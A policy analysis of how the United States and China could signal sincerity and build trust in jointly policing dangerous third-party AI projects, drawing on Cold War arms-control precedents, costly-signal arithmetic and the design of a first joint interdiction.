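The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It required ships watching the other side to keep a safe distance and to use agreed signals when they manoeuvred nearby. Neither navy could simulate attacks on the other's ships or shine searchlights on their bridges. Each would normally give three to five days' notice of activities that endangered shipping or aircraft. The navies would exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review the agreement.

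The agreement seems to have reduced the danger, although it did not limit the number of ships, their weapons or where they went. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. The navies kept in contact under the agreement even as relations worsened in the early 1980s. Clashes still occurred, and in February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage through waters Moscow claimed in the Black Sea.

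The agreement was a weak signal of Soviet intentions, because a hostile navy has as much reason as a peaceful one to avoid losing a ship by accident. It was useful because it gave captains information they could act on, such as whether an approaching ship was going to turn, even if neither navy thought well of the other.

### The Stockholm inspections of 1986

At Stockholm in September 1986, the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states, including nearly every country in Europe, agreed to open their military exercises to one another. Each would give at least 42 days' notice of a land exercise involving 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and would invite observers if it involved 17,000 troops. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection, and the other could not refuse. The host had to admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request and give them 48 hours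 to inspect from the ground, the air or both.

The states limited how much they had to reveal. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and each could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. The rules applied only between the Atlantic and the Urals, so they covered American troops in Europe but not bases in the United States.

Moscow had objected to inspections on its territory for decades, calling them a cover for spying. In August 1986 the chief of the Soviet General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, went to Stockholm himself to announce that his government would accept them. A year later American inspectors watched a Soviet exercise near Minsk, and Soviet inspectors soon visited an exercise in Turkey. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in December 1987, went much further and stationed inspectors permanently outside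 a missile plant in each country. Gorbachev was changing so much else at the time that it is hard to say how much of this the Stockholm agreement caused.

Unlike the naval agreement, this one was a fair signal of intentions. If the Soviet Union had been planning a surprise attack under cover of an exercise, it would have had to announce the exercise six weeks early or risk inspectors finding the troops. The agreement also gave NATO a way to check what Moscow said about its exercises. Inspections were more useful than invited observers both as a signal and as a check, because the host could decide what observers saw but could not choose when inspectors would arrive or what they would suspect.

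### Six measures, from light to heavy

Two governments that wanted to police third-party projects could be transparent with each other in at least six ways, each more demanding than the last.

| Measure | What an insincere state loses | What an honest state loses | How a state could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Little but embarrassment | Some embarrassment, and hints about weak security | Report only what would come out anyway |
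| Exchange of testing methods | Nothing, and a harvester gains | Tests that a rival could use to train its own models | Hand over old tests and keep the best ones |
| Sharing evaluation results | The excuse that a client's project is harmless | Clues to what its own models can do | Test a dangerous model half-heartedly so that it looks weak |
| Advance notice of enforcement | The freedom to drop an action quietly | Surprise, if word reaches the target | Announce only minor targets, or blame a leak when a raid fails |
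| Intelligence about a third party | A client, if the intelligence concerns one | Sources and methods | Pass on what the rival already knows |
| Observers at an action | The chance to exaggerate what it did | Its methods, and perhaps the goodwill of the host country | Raid a site after the people and equipment have left |

Telling a rival about incidents mainly prevents mistakes. Xiao warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that when trust is low, a rival may take the failure of an AI system for a deliberate attack. If an American operation against a criminal group's servers accidentally disabled a Chinese hospital's, Beijing would need to hear about it quickly. A Lawfare article suggests the US–Soviet hotline agreement of 1963 and a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents as models. Washington and Beijing announced a channel of this kind for AI incidents in September 2026. Notice is better evidence of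 sincerity when the news is damaging and would otherwise have stayed secret, for instance if Beijing told Washington that thieves had stolen a dangerous model from a developer under Beijing's protection.

Common testing methods would help the two governments agree on which projects are dangerous. Without them, a state shielding a client could call the client's model harmless, and its rival would struggle to prove otherwise. Verbal commitments alone are easy to evade. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" over military AI, so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different levels of autonomy. An insincere state could accept a common test without much regret, but it would then find it harder to make excuses for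 its clients.

Sharing the results of model tests commits a government more than sharing its testing methods. If Beijing reports that a model built in a friendly country gives real help with making a pathogen, Washington can ask why the developer is still in business. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, both governments can repeat the test, which leaves little room for cheating. If the model is unpublished, the government that hosts it could make it look safe by not trying very hard to draw out what it can do.

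Advance notice is harder to give for AI than it was for military exercises, because a developer can copy its model to another server within hours, while an army cannot hide a tank division overnight. Notice of an interdiction would therefore have to be very short, perhaps a few hours instead of the 42 days given for exercises. It would show the rival that the action was planned and went ahead as promised. It would also test whether the rival would keep the information secret. If the developer emptied its servers soon after Washington told Beijing about a raid, Washington would have reason to trust Beijing less, though the leak could have come from the American side.

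In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa appeared to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed that there was a test site, and Western governments pressed South Africa, which did not carry out the test. Moscow gave up very little by sharing this, because South Africa was not a friend of the Soviet Union, and the tip was no evidence of how Moscow would treat its own clients. Beijing would give stronger evidence of its sincerity by reporting an AI developer in a country friendly to China. Either kind of tip could lead to a joint operation, which raises other problems.

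Observers at an interdiction could confirm that police had seized the chips or switched off a data centre, but not that nobody had kept a copy of the model. As at Stockholm, it matters who chooses what is observed. An insincere government could invite its rival to watch a raid on a group it had long wanted to be rid of, but it would be much less willing to let the rival choose one name from a list and attend that raid.

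### What openness gives away

Openness can signal sincerity because it risks exposing the sender's misconduct. It can also leak secrets, which harms honest governments too. The best measure would therefore be likely to expose a cheating government while revealing little else. This is often difficult, because the records that would prove a government enforced the rules against its client would also reveal how it traces chips and whose communications it has been monitoring.

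AI safety work carries the added danger of making the rival's systems more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to carry them out. It adds that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside an AI system, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Such designs are useful to Chinese developers, who cannot buy the best American chips. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that the risk depends on the area of research, and assesses each area by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm.

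A harvester would gladly join most of these exchanges for the information it would gain, so its willingness to trade tests and send observers is not evidence of sincerity. A government that fears its rival is a harvester should pay more attention to what the rival agrees to show than to what it asks to see.

If the United States and China shared test results for their best models, Beijing would also probably learn more than Washington. Almost all Chinese models are open source, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, so American testers can already examine them. In July 2026 Washington was still restricting Anthropic's powerful Mythos 5 model to approved American users. Beijing might also have fewer test results to share at first. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a finding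 by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year.

The article *MAD problem* suggests that the United States and China could agree on how to test models and keep the results to themselves. It cites Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who notes that data for monitoring safety is hard to distinguish from information that matters for AI development. Withholding results protects secrets but leaves the rival with nothing to check. The states at Stockholm found a better balance by letting hosts close off sensitive sites while still admitting inspectors to the surrounding area.

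A government can also give its rival a lead that the rival can check for itself, as Moscow did with the South African tip. Washington could look at the test site, so Moscow did not have to explain how it had found it. Similarly, a government could give its rival the address of a suspicious data centre and let the rival confirm the rest with its own sources. In this respect, joint policing is easier than mutual inspection of AI programmes, because much of what the two governments would show each other belongs to third parties. They would still reveal how they enforce, but they could avoid showing their own models. As CSET observes, policymakers have to consider how they reveal a capability as well as whether to reveal it.

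### What analysts proposed for the 2026 talks

The presidents' agreement in May 2026 to open a dialogue on AI produced several proposals, most of them near the light end of the scale. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want technical experts to hold regular exchanges, not negotiations. Each side would explain how it tests models before release for a short list of dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and how it reduces those dangers. Neither would adopt a test or hold back a model in return for a concession. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in which each government does what it thinks sensible for its own reasons. Chip export controls and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

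MacCarthy and Schonander argue against two more ambitious plans. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain both countries' AI in some ways. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters including the use of AI by third parties and non-state actors, which comes closer to joint policing. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines should wait until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust.

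The plan suits two governments that distrust each other, because neither would risk much on the other's good behaviour. But with so little at risk, a free-rider could send its experts to every session, so attendance would be poor evidence of sincerity. The exchange would be more useful for joint policing if it produced a common test that the two governments later applied to other countries' projects.

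*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, is more cautious still. It supports talks and voluntary norms but opposes binding commitments and verifiable metrics. It reasonably argues that a country should not limit its own progress when its competitor may not do the same. But metrics for third-party enforcement, such as a count of the listed developers still operating, would not limit either country's AI, and without them neither government could show that it had kept its word.

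Chinese proposals give third parties a more central role. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, suggests starting with misuse by non-state actors, as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The two governments would identify categories of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also work together against AI misuse by terrorists and transnational criminal groups. Xiao also proposes designated emergency contact points, which might later grow into a fuller crisis channel, and a way for the governments to notify each other of vulnerabilities in AI systems.

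Starting with criminals and terrorists makes agreement easier but would reveal little about either government, since neither is likely to want to protect them. A negative list could help later, if the two governments applied it to developers with powerful friends. Xiao also asks both to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. That would be a small reassurance, though a government could easily comply and still impose them a few weeks later.

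Another approach is to prepare now for cooperation that may only become possible later. A RAND paper of May 2026, summarized in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), proposes five lines of effort for such planning. Its premise is that the United States gains from preserving the option of future engagement with China. Early preparation suits transparency measures because trained inspectors, agreed tests and working contacts take time to create. Without them, the two governments would have to act on guesses if a dangerous third-party project suddenly appeared.

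### Visibility in place of trust

Thorbecke thinks trust between Washington and Beijing is unrealistic but mutual visibility is achievable. Each side needs to see enough of the other's fears about AI, and of how it is addressing them, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. She quotes Sheehan's argument that without this visibility, leaders will assume the other side has given up safety to race ahead. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, makes a similar case under the heading "Mutual self-interest required, not mutual trust".

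Transparency can produce trust in Kydd's sense, which is the probability one side assigns to the other being a sincere partner. If Washington can see that Beijing keeps shutting down listed developers, including those in friendly countries, that probability should rise. But the dialogue would mostly show Washington what Beijing fears, rather than what it does about its clients.

Transparency can also partly substitute for trust while trust is still low. In the two-round game, even a very suspicious state can risk a small first step, but only because each side will see whether the other took it. If the two governments cut off one developer at a time and could confirm each closure within days, a government that cheated would gain the advantage of only one closure before the other stopped.

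This protection depends on having time to respond. A government that discovers its partner has spared a small fraud operation can hold back its own next interdiction. But if the partner has spared a project weeks away from a working biological weapon, even perfect visibility may leave too little time to respond.

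## Acting together against a third party

A government that receives a tip about a dangerous AI project can act alone or ask the government that sent the tip to help. If they act together, each sees the other do some of the work, which is usually better evidence of sincerity than a pledge or a report. But the United States and China could spend years raiding groups they both oppose without learning whether either would act against a project run by one of its own friends.

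### Four kinds of target

The theory of costly signals suggests that taking part in a joint interdiction reassures a partner only to the extent that an insincere state would have refused. This is the report's own inference, and the numbers that illustrate it are guesses.

Let *s* be the chance that a sincere state would take part in a given interdiction and *i* the chance that an insincere one would. If the partner's trust was *t* beforehand, then after seeing the state take part it should be:

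*ts* / (*ts* + (1 − *t*)*i*)

When *s* and *i* are equal, the formula returns *t*, so the partner has learned nothing. The table applies it to Washington's trust in Beijing, which starts at 0.20.

| Target | Chance a sincere Beijing takes part | Chance an insincere Beijing takes part | Washington's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common enemy | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Washington's client | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
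| Neutral party | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Beijing's client | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Joint action against a common enemy, such as a gang that robs people in both countries, shows that the two governments share an interest, which both probably knew already. A refusal would reveal more. On these numbers, it would cut Washington's trust in Beijing from 0.20 to 0.11, because hardly any sincere government would refuse.

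If the target is a developer in a country allied with the United States, Beijing would have good reason to help with a raid even if it were insincere. A shielder would lose nothing by helping, and a harvester might gain the developer's engineers. But the raid would give Beijing strong evidence of Washington's sincerity, because Washington would be acting against an ally.

A neutral party is harder to classify. If both governments are courting the country that hosts the project, whichever leads the raid will lose some goodwill there, so a government that wants to free-ride will find reasons to let the other lead. Beijing's participation is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity if Beijing itself makes the demand on the host than if it sends a message of support.

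A government gives the strongest evidence of sincerity when it acts against its own client, because shielders and free-riders both want to avoid doing so. But a government may be glad to get rid of a client that has become a nuisance, and a harvester may give up a minor client to gain a place in joint operations. So the client has to be one that its patron values, and the patron should not be able to keep the project's technology.

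### The Kalahari test site, 1977

The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent President Carter the tip about South Africa's nuclear test site in early August 1977. Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to keep a new nuclear state from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan, and Soviet diplomats approached France and West Germany.

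Washington checked his claim. Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, drafted a reply in *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* asking Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and layout. American satellite photographs soon confirmed that the site existed. Bidgood and Potter, in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*, note that an American satellite had photographed the site on 4 July, a month before the Soviet message, though it is unclear when anyone studied the pictures.

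The Soviet Union had no relations with the South African government and left the diplomacy to others. Bidgood and Potter think its main risk was exposing a spy in South Africa. Most of the burden fell on South Africa's Western suppliers. According to a cable from the U.S. State Department (1977), Washington told France that the two countries, as the main suppliers of South Africa's nuclear equipment, had "an urgent and grave responsibility" to prevent an explosion. Although a quarrel could damage American aims in Rhodesia and Namibia, Carter warned South Africa that a test would have "most serious consequences" for its relations with the United States.

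Another cable, the U.S. State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), shows that Washington demanded assurances that South Africa had no nuclear explosives and did not intend to develop any, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that South Africa would carry out no nuclear test of any kind. By the end of the month South Africa had given all three, as the Wilson Center's *Cable from South African Embassy in the US* (1977) records. American intelligence analysts still expected South Africa to continue its weapons programme and eventually test a bomb, as Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1977), reported in *Information Items*. South Africa did later acquire nuclear weapons, so the pressure stopped a test but not the programme.

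White House officials nevertheless said that the cooperation had helped ease relations with Moscow, which Carter's criticism of the Soviet treatment of dissidents had strained, according to NZPA's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a 1977 news agency report relaying the New York Times. The officials were impressed that Brezhnev had written privately and in a reasonable tone when he could have publicly denounced South Africa and blamed the West for supplying it.

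Brezhnev's discretion was better evidence of sincerity than the tip itself. Moscow gave up little by passing on the tip because South Africa was the West's customer, but an insincere government would have been tempted to use the discovery as propaganda. Within about two weeks, however, TASS, the Soviet state news agency, was accusing the United States, Israel and NATO countries of helping South Africa to build the bomb. Nonproarchive's *South African Nuclear Situation* (2023) summarises a British file noting that the accusations came just before an anti-apartheid conference in Lagos.

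Moscow had more reason than Washington to increase its trust in its rival, because it saw the United States and France pressure a country they had supplied. At the UN that September, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed American nuclear aid to South Africa in what the American ambassador called "careful and moderate" terms. But Bidgood and Potter attribute the cooperation to a shared view of the threat, which may also explain Gromyko's restraint.

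### China and the sanctions on North Korea

China's support for sanctions on North Korea comes closer to a state acting against its own client. China has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 1961 and is by far its largest trading partner. In August, September and December 2017, after North Korean missile and nuclear tests, China voted for three rounds of UN sanctions. These banned North Korean exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles and capped imports of refined oil, among other measures.

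At first China strictly enforced the bans on North Korean exports. According to Chinese customs data, imports from North Korea fell from about $2.6 billion in 2016 to roughly $200 million in 2018. North Korea lost the most, but Chinese traders and seafood processors near the border lost business too. The customs figures leave out smuggling, which soon became considerable. The UN's panel of experts estimated that North Korea exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, mostly by transferring it at sea to Chinese barges.

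Beijing's diplomatic support for the sanctions on North Korea also faded. In December 2019 China and Russia proposed lifting some of them, and in May 2022 they vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened them. In March 2024 China abstained when Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts, the UN's main source of independent reporting on violations.

The US government never settled on what China's actions had shown. President Trump praised China's help several times in 2017, but days after the December vote he publicly accused it of letting oil reach North Korea. His administration had also cut a small Chinese bank off from the American financial system over its North Korean business.

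China's cooperation is harder to interpret because it came under pressure. Trump had offered Beijing better trade terms in return for help, and he was threatening North Korea with a war that China badly wanted to avoid, so even an insincere government might well have enforced the sanctions. If the chance of that was 0.4 rather than the 0.1 in the table, seeing China act against its client should have raised American trust only from 0.20 to about 0.27. Coercion can produce an interdiction, but that interdiction is weaker evidence of what the partner will do once the pressure ends.

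The later decline in enforcement is equally ambiguous. By mid-2018 Trump had met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, and the danger of war had receded. China may have relaxed enforcement because it had only ever wanted to prevent a war, or because it thought the sanctions had worked and that talks called for some relief. US-China relations were also worsening for other reasons. A joint AI agreement would be vulnerable to the same problem, since each government could treat its enforcement as a favour and withdraw it during trade disputes.

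### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In May 2003 President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, an arrangement for stopping shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials at sea, in the air and on land. Eleven states agreed on its principles that September. Participants promise to use their existing powers, for example by inspecting ships in their own ports or letting others board ships that fly their flags. More than 100 states have since endorsed it, including Russia, which joined in 2004.

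China stayed out. It said it shared the aim of non-proliferation but doubted that stopping ships this way was always legal under international law. It put less stress on its other reasons, which were that the obvious target was North Korea and that joining could have meant foreign navies stopping ships close to the Chinese coast under rules China had not helped write.

Most participants in the Proliferation Security Initiative had to do little. In October 2003 a German shipping company, at its government's request, diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying parts for uranium-enrichment machines, and inspectors removed the cargo in Italy. American officials presented this as a success for the initiative, though accounts differ on whether it deserved the credit.

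China's refusal to join the initiative was poor evidence of insincerity, because many sincere governments would also decline to join one designed by a rival. Suppose a sincere China had a 30 per cent chance of joining and an insincere one a 20 per cent chance. Its refusal should then have lowered American trust in its sincerity only from 0.20 to 0.18. China supported non-proliferation in other ways in the same period, including by joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts nuclear exports, in 2004. Washington continued to urge China to join the initiative and worked with Beijing in the six-party talks on North Korea, which China hosted from August 2003.

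For AI, the case suggests that the two governments should write the rules of joint interdiction together, even if that takes longer. If the United States drafted them and invited China to sign, Washington would learn little from a refusal.

### Superpower collusion and the need for trust

Coe and Vaynman offer a theory of why the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. They use a game-theoretic model to combine two older explanations. In one, the non-proliferation regime is a grand bargain in which most states give up the bomb on condition that others do too. In the other, it is a cartel run by the superpowers. In Coe and Vaynman's model, most states comply by choice, and the superpowers collude to coerce the few that will not. Coercing many states would take too many resources, but the bargain would unravel if nobody coerced the holdouts.

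Each superpower had learned that a client with its own bomb was hard to manage. France became a difficult ally for Washington, as China did for Moscow. Coe and Vaynman argue that this made both superpowers more willing to accept the burdens of enforcement, including against their own allies. They tested this theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation.

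The negotiation of the treaty included a concession that passes the four-target test fairly well. Moscow insisted that states without nuclear weapons have no access to them in any form, while Washington was considering a shared NATO nuclear force. According to the Wilson Center, Washington gave up the right to transfer control of nuclear weapons to its allies, but they could still host the weapons and join in planning their use. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025) says that Moscow allegedly accepted this more limited sharing in return. The concession somewhat hurt Washington's standing with its own allies. The Soviet Union had earlier ended its nuclear help to China, but because the two had fallen out, this is weak evidence of its sincerity towards Washington.

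A patron that has its own reasons to restrain its clients may not need to trust its rival much. Adding one term to the one-round game can show this. The term, *b*, is what a government gains from restraining its own client, whatever its rival does, and it is not part of Coe and Vaynman's model. A sincere state then needs trust of at least (1 − *b*)/2 before it enforces. This threshold is 0.5 when *b* is 0, as before, and 0.1 when *b* is 0.8. If *b* is above 1, a sincere state should enforce even if it is sure that its rival will not.

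When *b* is above 1, an insincere state should enforce too, for the same reason. So when interests coincide completely, the two governments can cooperate without trust, but they learn nothing about each other's sincerity by doing so. That hardly matters while the interests last, but a long record of such cooperation would be little help in predicting how a partner would behave if its interests changed. When *b* is between 0 and 1, a sincere state needs less trust than before and an insincere one still does not enforce, so enforcement remains evidence of sincerity.

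The Cold War record looks more like this middle case than like perfect agreement. Bidgood and Potter report that American and Soviet officials cooperated routinely after India's nuclear test in 1974. They consulted at a high level every six months during much of the Carter and Reagan presidencies, and the cooperation survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In talks on export controls, Moscow often sided with Washington more readily than France, West Germany and Japan did. The superpowers generally had little trust in each other in most of those years, but each could still expect the other to act on this problem. Avoiding exploitation, one of Coe and Vaynman's two reasons for collusion, would not have mattered if their interests had coincided completely.

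The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that unruly clients explain so much of the superpowers' cooperation on non-proliferation. In the forum that Maddux introduces, he argues that they turned to it mainly because each had become able to destroy the other and both wanted a stable Europe. He thinks the Soviets worried much more about West Germany than about China. If he is right, the precedent is less encouraging for AI, where neither government is sure that a stable balance exists. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asks whether a rising China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. She was writing about nuclear weapons, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that great-power competition is now eroding cooperation even on those.

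*b* may not be large for AI. An ally with its own very capable systems might depend less on its patron, as France did once it had nuclear weapons. But most clients would probably rent computing power from their patron's companies or build on its models, so they would be customers as well as potential sources of trouble. A patron may prefer to stay on good terms with such a client unless the client's project is dangerous enough to threaten the patron.

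### What an AI interdiction could look like

Three kinds of action seem feasible with ordinary police, customs and regulatory powers.

| Action | What the partner can check | How the target could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing smuggled chips | The number of chips and their serial numbers | Buy more, at a higher price |
| Cutting off rented computing power | Little, unless the cloud company shares its records | Rent from another company, perhaps within days |
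| Disrupting a criminal group's AI operation | Arrests, and servers that go offline | Rebuild from copies of its models |

Chips are the easiest to verify, because officials can count them and an observer can compare serial numbers with a shipping list. They are also the most awkward subject between the two governments, because Washington treats many chips bound for China as smuggled goods and Beijing would not help stop them. A joint seizure would therefore have to involve chips headed to a third party that both governments had agreed should not get them.

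Joint action helps most in cutting off rented computing power, because a customer that one country's cloud companies drop can move to the other's. Washington's legal reach over such customers may grow, as MacCarthy and Schonander note that some members of Congress want tough limits on who can use American technology in data centres in third countries. If Washington gained that power and used it only against China's friends, Beijing would have reason to see the policing as a cover for competition.

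Both governments find criminal operations the easiest target to discuss. After the summit in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Xiao suggests cooperation against AI-enabled fraud, including technical standards that would let each country's tools recognise content generated by the other's systems. A raid on a fraud ring would be evidence of sincerity only if some of the harm fell on somebody that each government wanted to protect.

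### Designing a first joint case

Acting against a common enemy can still impose a cost on a friend. A criminal group might use its own AI models to break into banks in the United States and China, renting computing power from one data centre in a country allied with the United States and another in a country close to China. Both data centres make good money from the group, and the companies that own them have friends in their local governments. Washington would get the first data centre to cut the group off, and Beijing would get the second to do the same.

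Neither government wants to protect the group, but an insincere one would hesitate to upset the owner of the data centre or the officials who back him. If a sincere government would carry out the operation 80 per cent of the time and an insincere one 40 per cent of the time, a success would raise a partner's trust from 0.20 to 0.33. That is a much larger gain than a raid on an isolated gang would produce, but it is still below the 0.50 that a sincere state needs before it enters the main agreement.

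Either government could propose a group as a target, and the operation would go ahead only after both had confirmed from their own sources that the group was dangerous. Independent confirmation matters because a partner can be right about a site but wrong, or dishonest, about how urgent the danger is. In 1977 Washington confirmed Moscow's report of a nuclear test site in the Kalahari before it put pressure on South Africa. Soviet diplomats also claimed that South Africa was completing a weapon, but the State Department told its embassy in Tokyo that its information did not suggest a test was imminent.

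The shared evidence file would contain facts that the other side could check, such as account names, payment records, samples of the group's attack software and the dates of its break-ins. Neither government would need to reveal how it found them. Each would learn the address of the data centre on its own side, and would learn the other address only after the operation was over.

The two governments could divide the work. Each would deal only with its own friend, at an agreed hour, and neither would send officers to the other's site. A third country would send inspectors to both sites to confirm that the group's machines were off. American officials considered a similar arrangement in 1977. One planning document, since published by the National Security Archive, proposed adding a country that did not supply South Africa's nuclear programme, such as Canada or Britain, to make an on-site inspection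 more credible. For AI, the inspectors should come from a country that does not sell large amounts of chips or cloud services to either government's friends or rivals, which would rule out many of the countries with the best experts.

The inspectors would seal the group's models and data, and neither government would receive a copy. A government that joined the raid to obtain the group's technology would then gain little from the raid itself. The companies that own the data centres would get some compensation for lost rent, provided they did not take the group back.

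### How the first case could fail

A joint raid is most likely to fail because of a leak. If the group empties only the data centre on the American side, the warning probably came from someone who knew that address, which suggests a leak from Washington or its ally. If it empties both, nobody can tell who talked. The two governments should agree beforehand that one failed raid will not end the cooperation, and that they will try again with fewer people informed. An insincere government could exploit this agreement by tipping off the group and blaming bad luck, but doing so repeatedly would look suspicious.

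Acting against the wrong target would do more harm. The group might share its servers with a university or a hospital, or one government might have exaggerated the evidence to embarrass a friend of the other. Independent confirmation reduces this risk but does not remove it, because both governments could rely on the same bad informant. The operation should therefore begin with a freeze that the data centres can reverse within minutes, and the inspectors should destroy nothing for several weeks. The two governments would also have to agree in advance who compensates innocent customers, because a later dispute over even a modest bill could end the arrangement.

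Both governments will want the credit. They could agree on the text and timing of a joint statement, but officials would still brief their own newspapers. In August 1977 the Soviet Union publicly accused the West while privately cooperating with it against South Africa's nuclear test, and the cooperation survived. Ordinary boasting should be tolerable too. It would be more damaging for one side to claim that it had acted alone while the other protected the group. The ally that had just given up a paying customer would conclude that its patron had let it be humiliated for nothing, and would be less likely to help the next time.

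The host country might refuse to comply even if its patron threatens to withhold loans, weapons or chips. A sincere patron may therefore fail to change the host's behavior within the agreed time, and its partner may not believe that it tried. The third country's inspectors could help by reporting what the patron had done. If Beijing had suspended a loan to the host and still failed, Washington should treat that as much stronger evidence of sincerity than an unanswered letter.

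## Ordering the moves and responding to each reply

One successful raid would probably not build enough trust for the main agreement, so the two governments would need several moves. They would have to choose their order and decide in advance what to do if a reply came late, fell short or never came.

The best-known plan for such a series is graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), which the psychologist Charles Osgood published in full in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962).

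### Osgood's rules

Osgood thought the arms race sustained itself because each side's weapons frightened the other into building more. He wanted one side to start the same process in reverse, with peaceful steps that its rival could imitate. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) reports two of his examples. The United States could make its early-warning system work in both directions, to show that it did not intend to strike first, or it could withdraw from some of its foreign bases.

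An essay in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six of his rules. The initiator announces each step before taking it, describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites a reply in some form. It then carries out the step on schedule. The steps should vary in kind and place, and the rival should not be able to predict them before they are announced. The initiator should continue for a considerable time even if the rival does nothing or tension rises elsewhere.

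The initiator does not demand any particular reply because, as Matthew Bunn explains in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (2023), the rival would probably think any specific demand asked too much when tension is high. If the rival replies, the initiator takes a somewhat larger step. If the rival does something warlike, the initiator gives a "measured response", strong enough to avoid looking weak but mild enough to allow further progress. According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, the initiator keeps its ability to retaliate throughout.

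According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each of Osgood's steps must be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the rival that something has really changed. *Unilateral Initiatives* adds that no step should be so extensive that the rival cannot reciprocate.

These limits resemble the separating range in Kydd's model, but Osgood's lower limit requires a move large enough to be noticed, while Kydd's requires one that is hard to fake. If Washington let Beijing choose its reply, Beijing could meet Osgood's limit but not Kydd's by closing a large fraud ring it had never protected. Osgood worried mostly about two frightened powers misreading each other, so he wrote less about a rival that understood the initiator and meant to take advantage.

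### GRIT, tit-for-tat and negotiated exchange

Bunn and Holloway (1998) compare GRIT with two other strategies in *Arms Control without Treaties*. In tit-for-tat, a state takes one cooperative step without asking for anything and then copies whatever its rival does. In what they call conditional reciprocity, which amounts to a negotiated exchange, a state offers to act if its rival takes a specified step.

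| | GRIT | Tit-for-tat | Negotiated exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening move | Washington announces that it will cut off a developer, promises more steps and invites a reply | Washington cuts off a developer and lets the news get out | Washington offers to cut off a developer if Beijing cuts off a named one |
| Who chooses the reply | Beijing | Beijing | Washington |
| If Beijing does nothing | Washington takes further small steps | Washington waits | Washington withdraws the offer |
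| If Beijing exploits the move | Washington retaliates moderately | Washington retaliates in kind | Washington withdraws and may retaliate |

Tit-for-tat is easy to try, but it works badly when trust is low, because a suspicious rival may not see a single unexplained step as cooperation. Quantitative studies that Bunn and Holloway cite found GRIT much more effective than tit-for-tat. A single gesture with no request for reciprocity seems too little to overcome bureaucratic inertia in the rival government. Tit-for-tat also prolongs the effects of mistakes. If Beijing mistook a cloud company's commercial decision for an American breach and retaliated, Washington would retaliate in turn.

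GRIT makes the initiator's purpose clearer and can continue if the rival does not respond at first, but it exposes the initiator to larger losses. With the payoffs used so far, a sincere state loses α each time its rival fails to answer a step worth α. It would lose 0.4 over four unanswered steps of 0.1, and a free-riding rival would benefit from all four.

A negotiated exchange protects the initiator from that loss and from critics at home, who cannot easily complain about a concession that the rival has to match. But an initiator that risks nothing proves little about its sincerity, and Bunn and Holloway think such an offer is less likely than GRIT to change a rival's view of the initiator as an enemy. An insincere rival can also drag out the negotiations.

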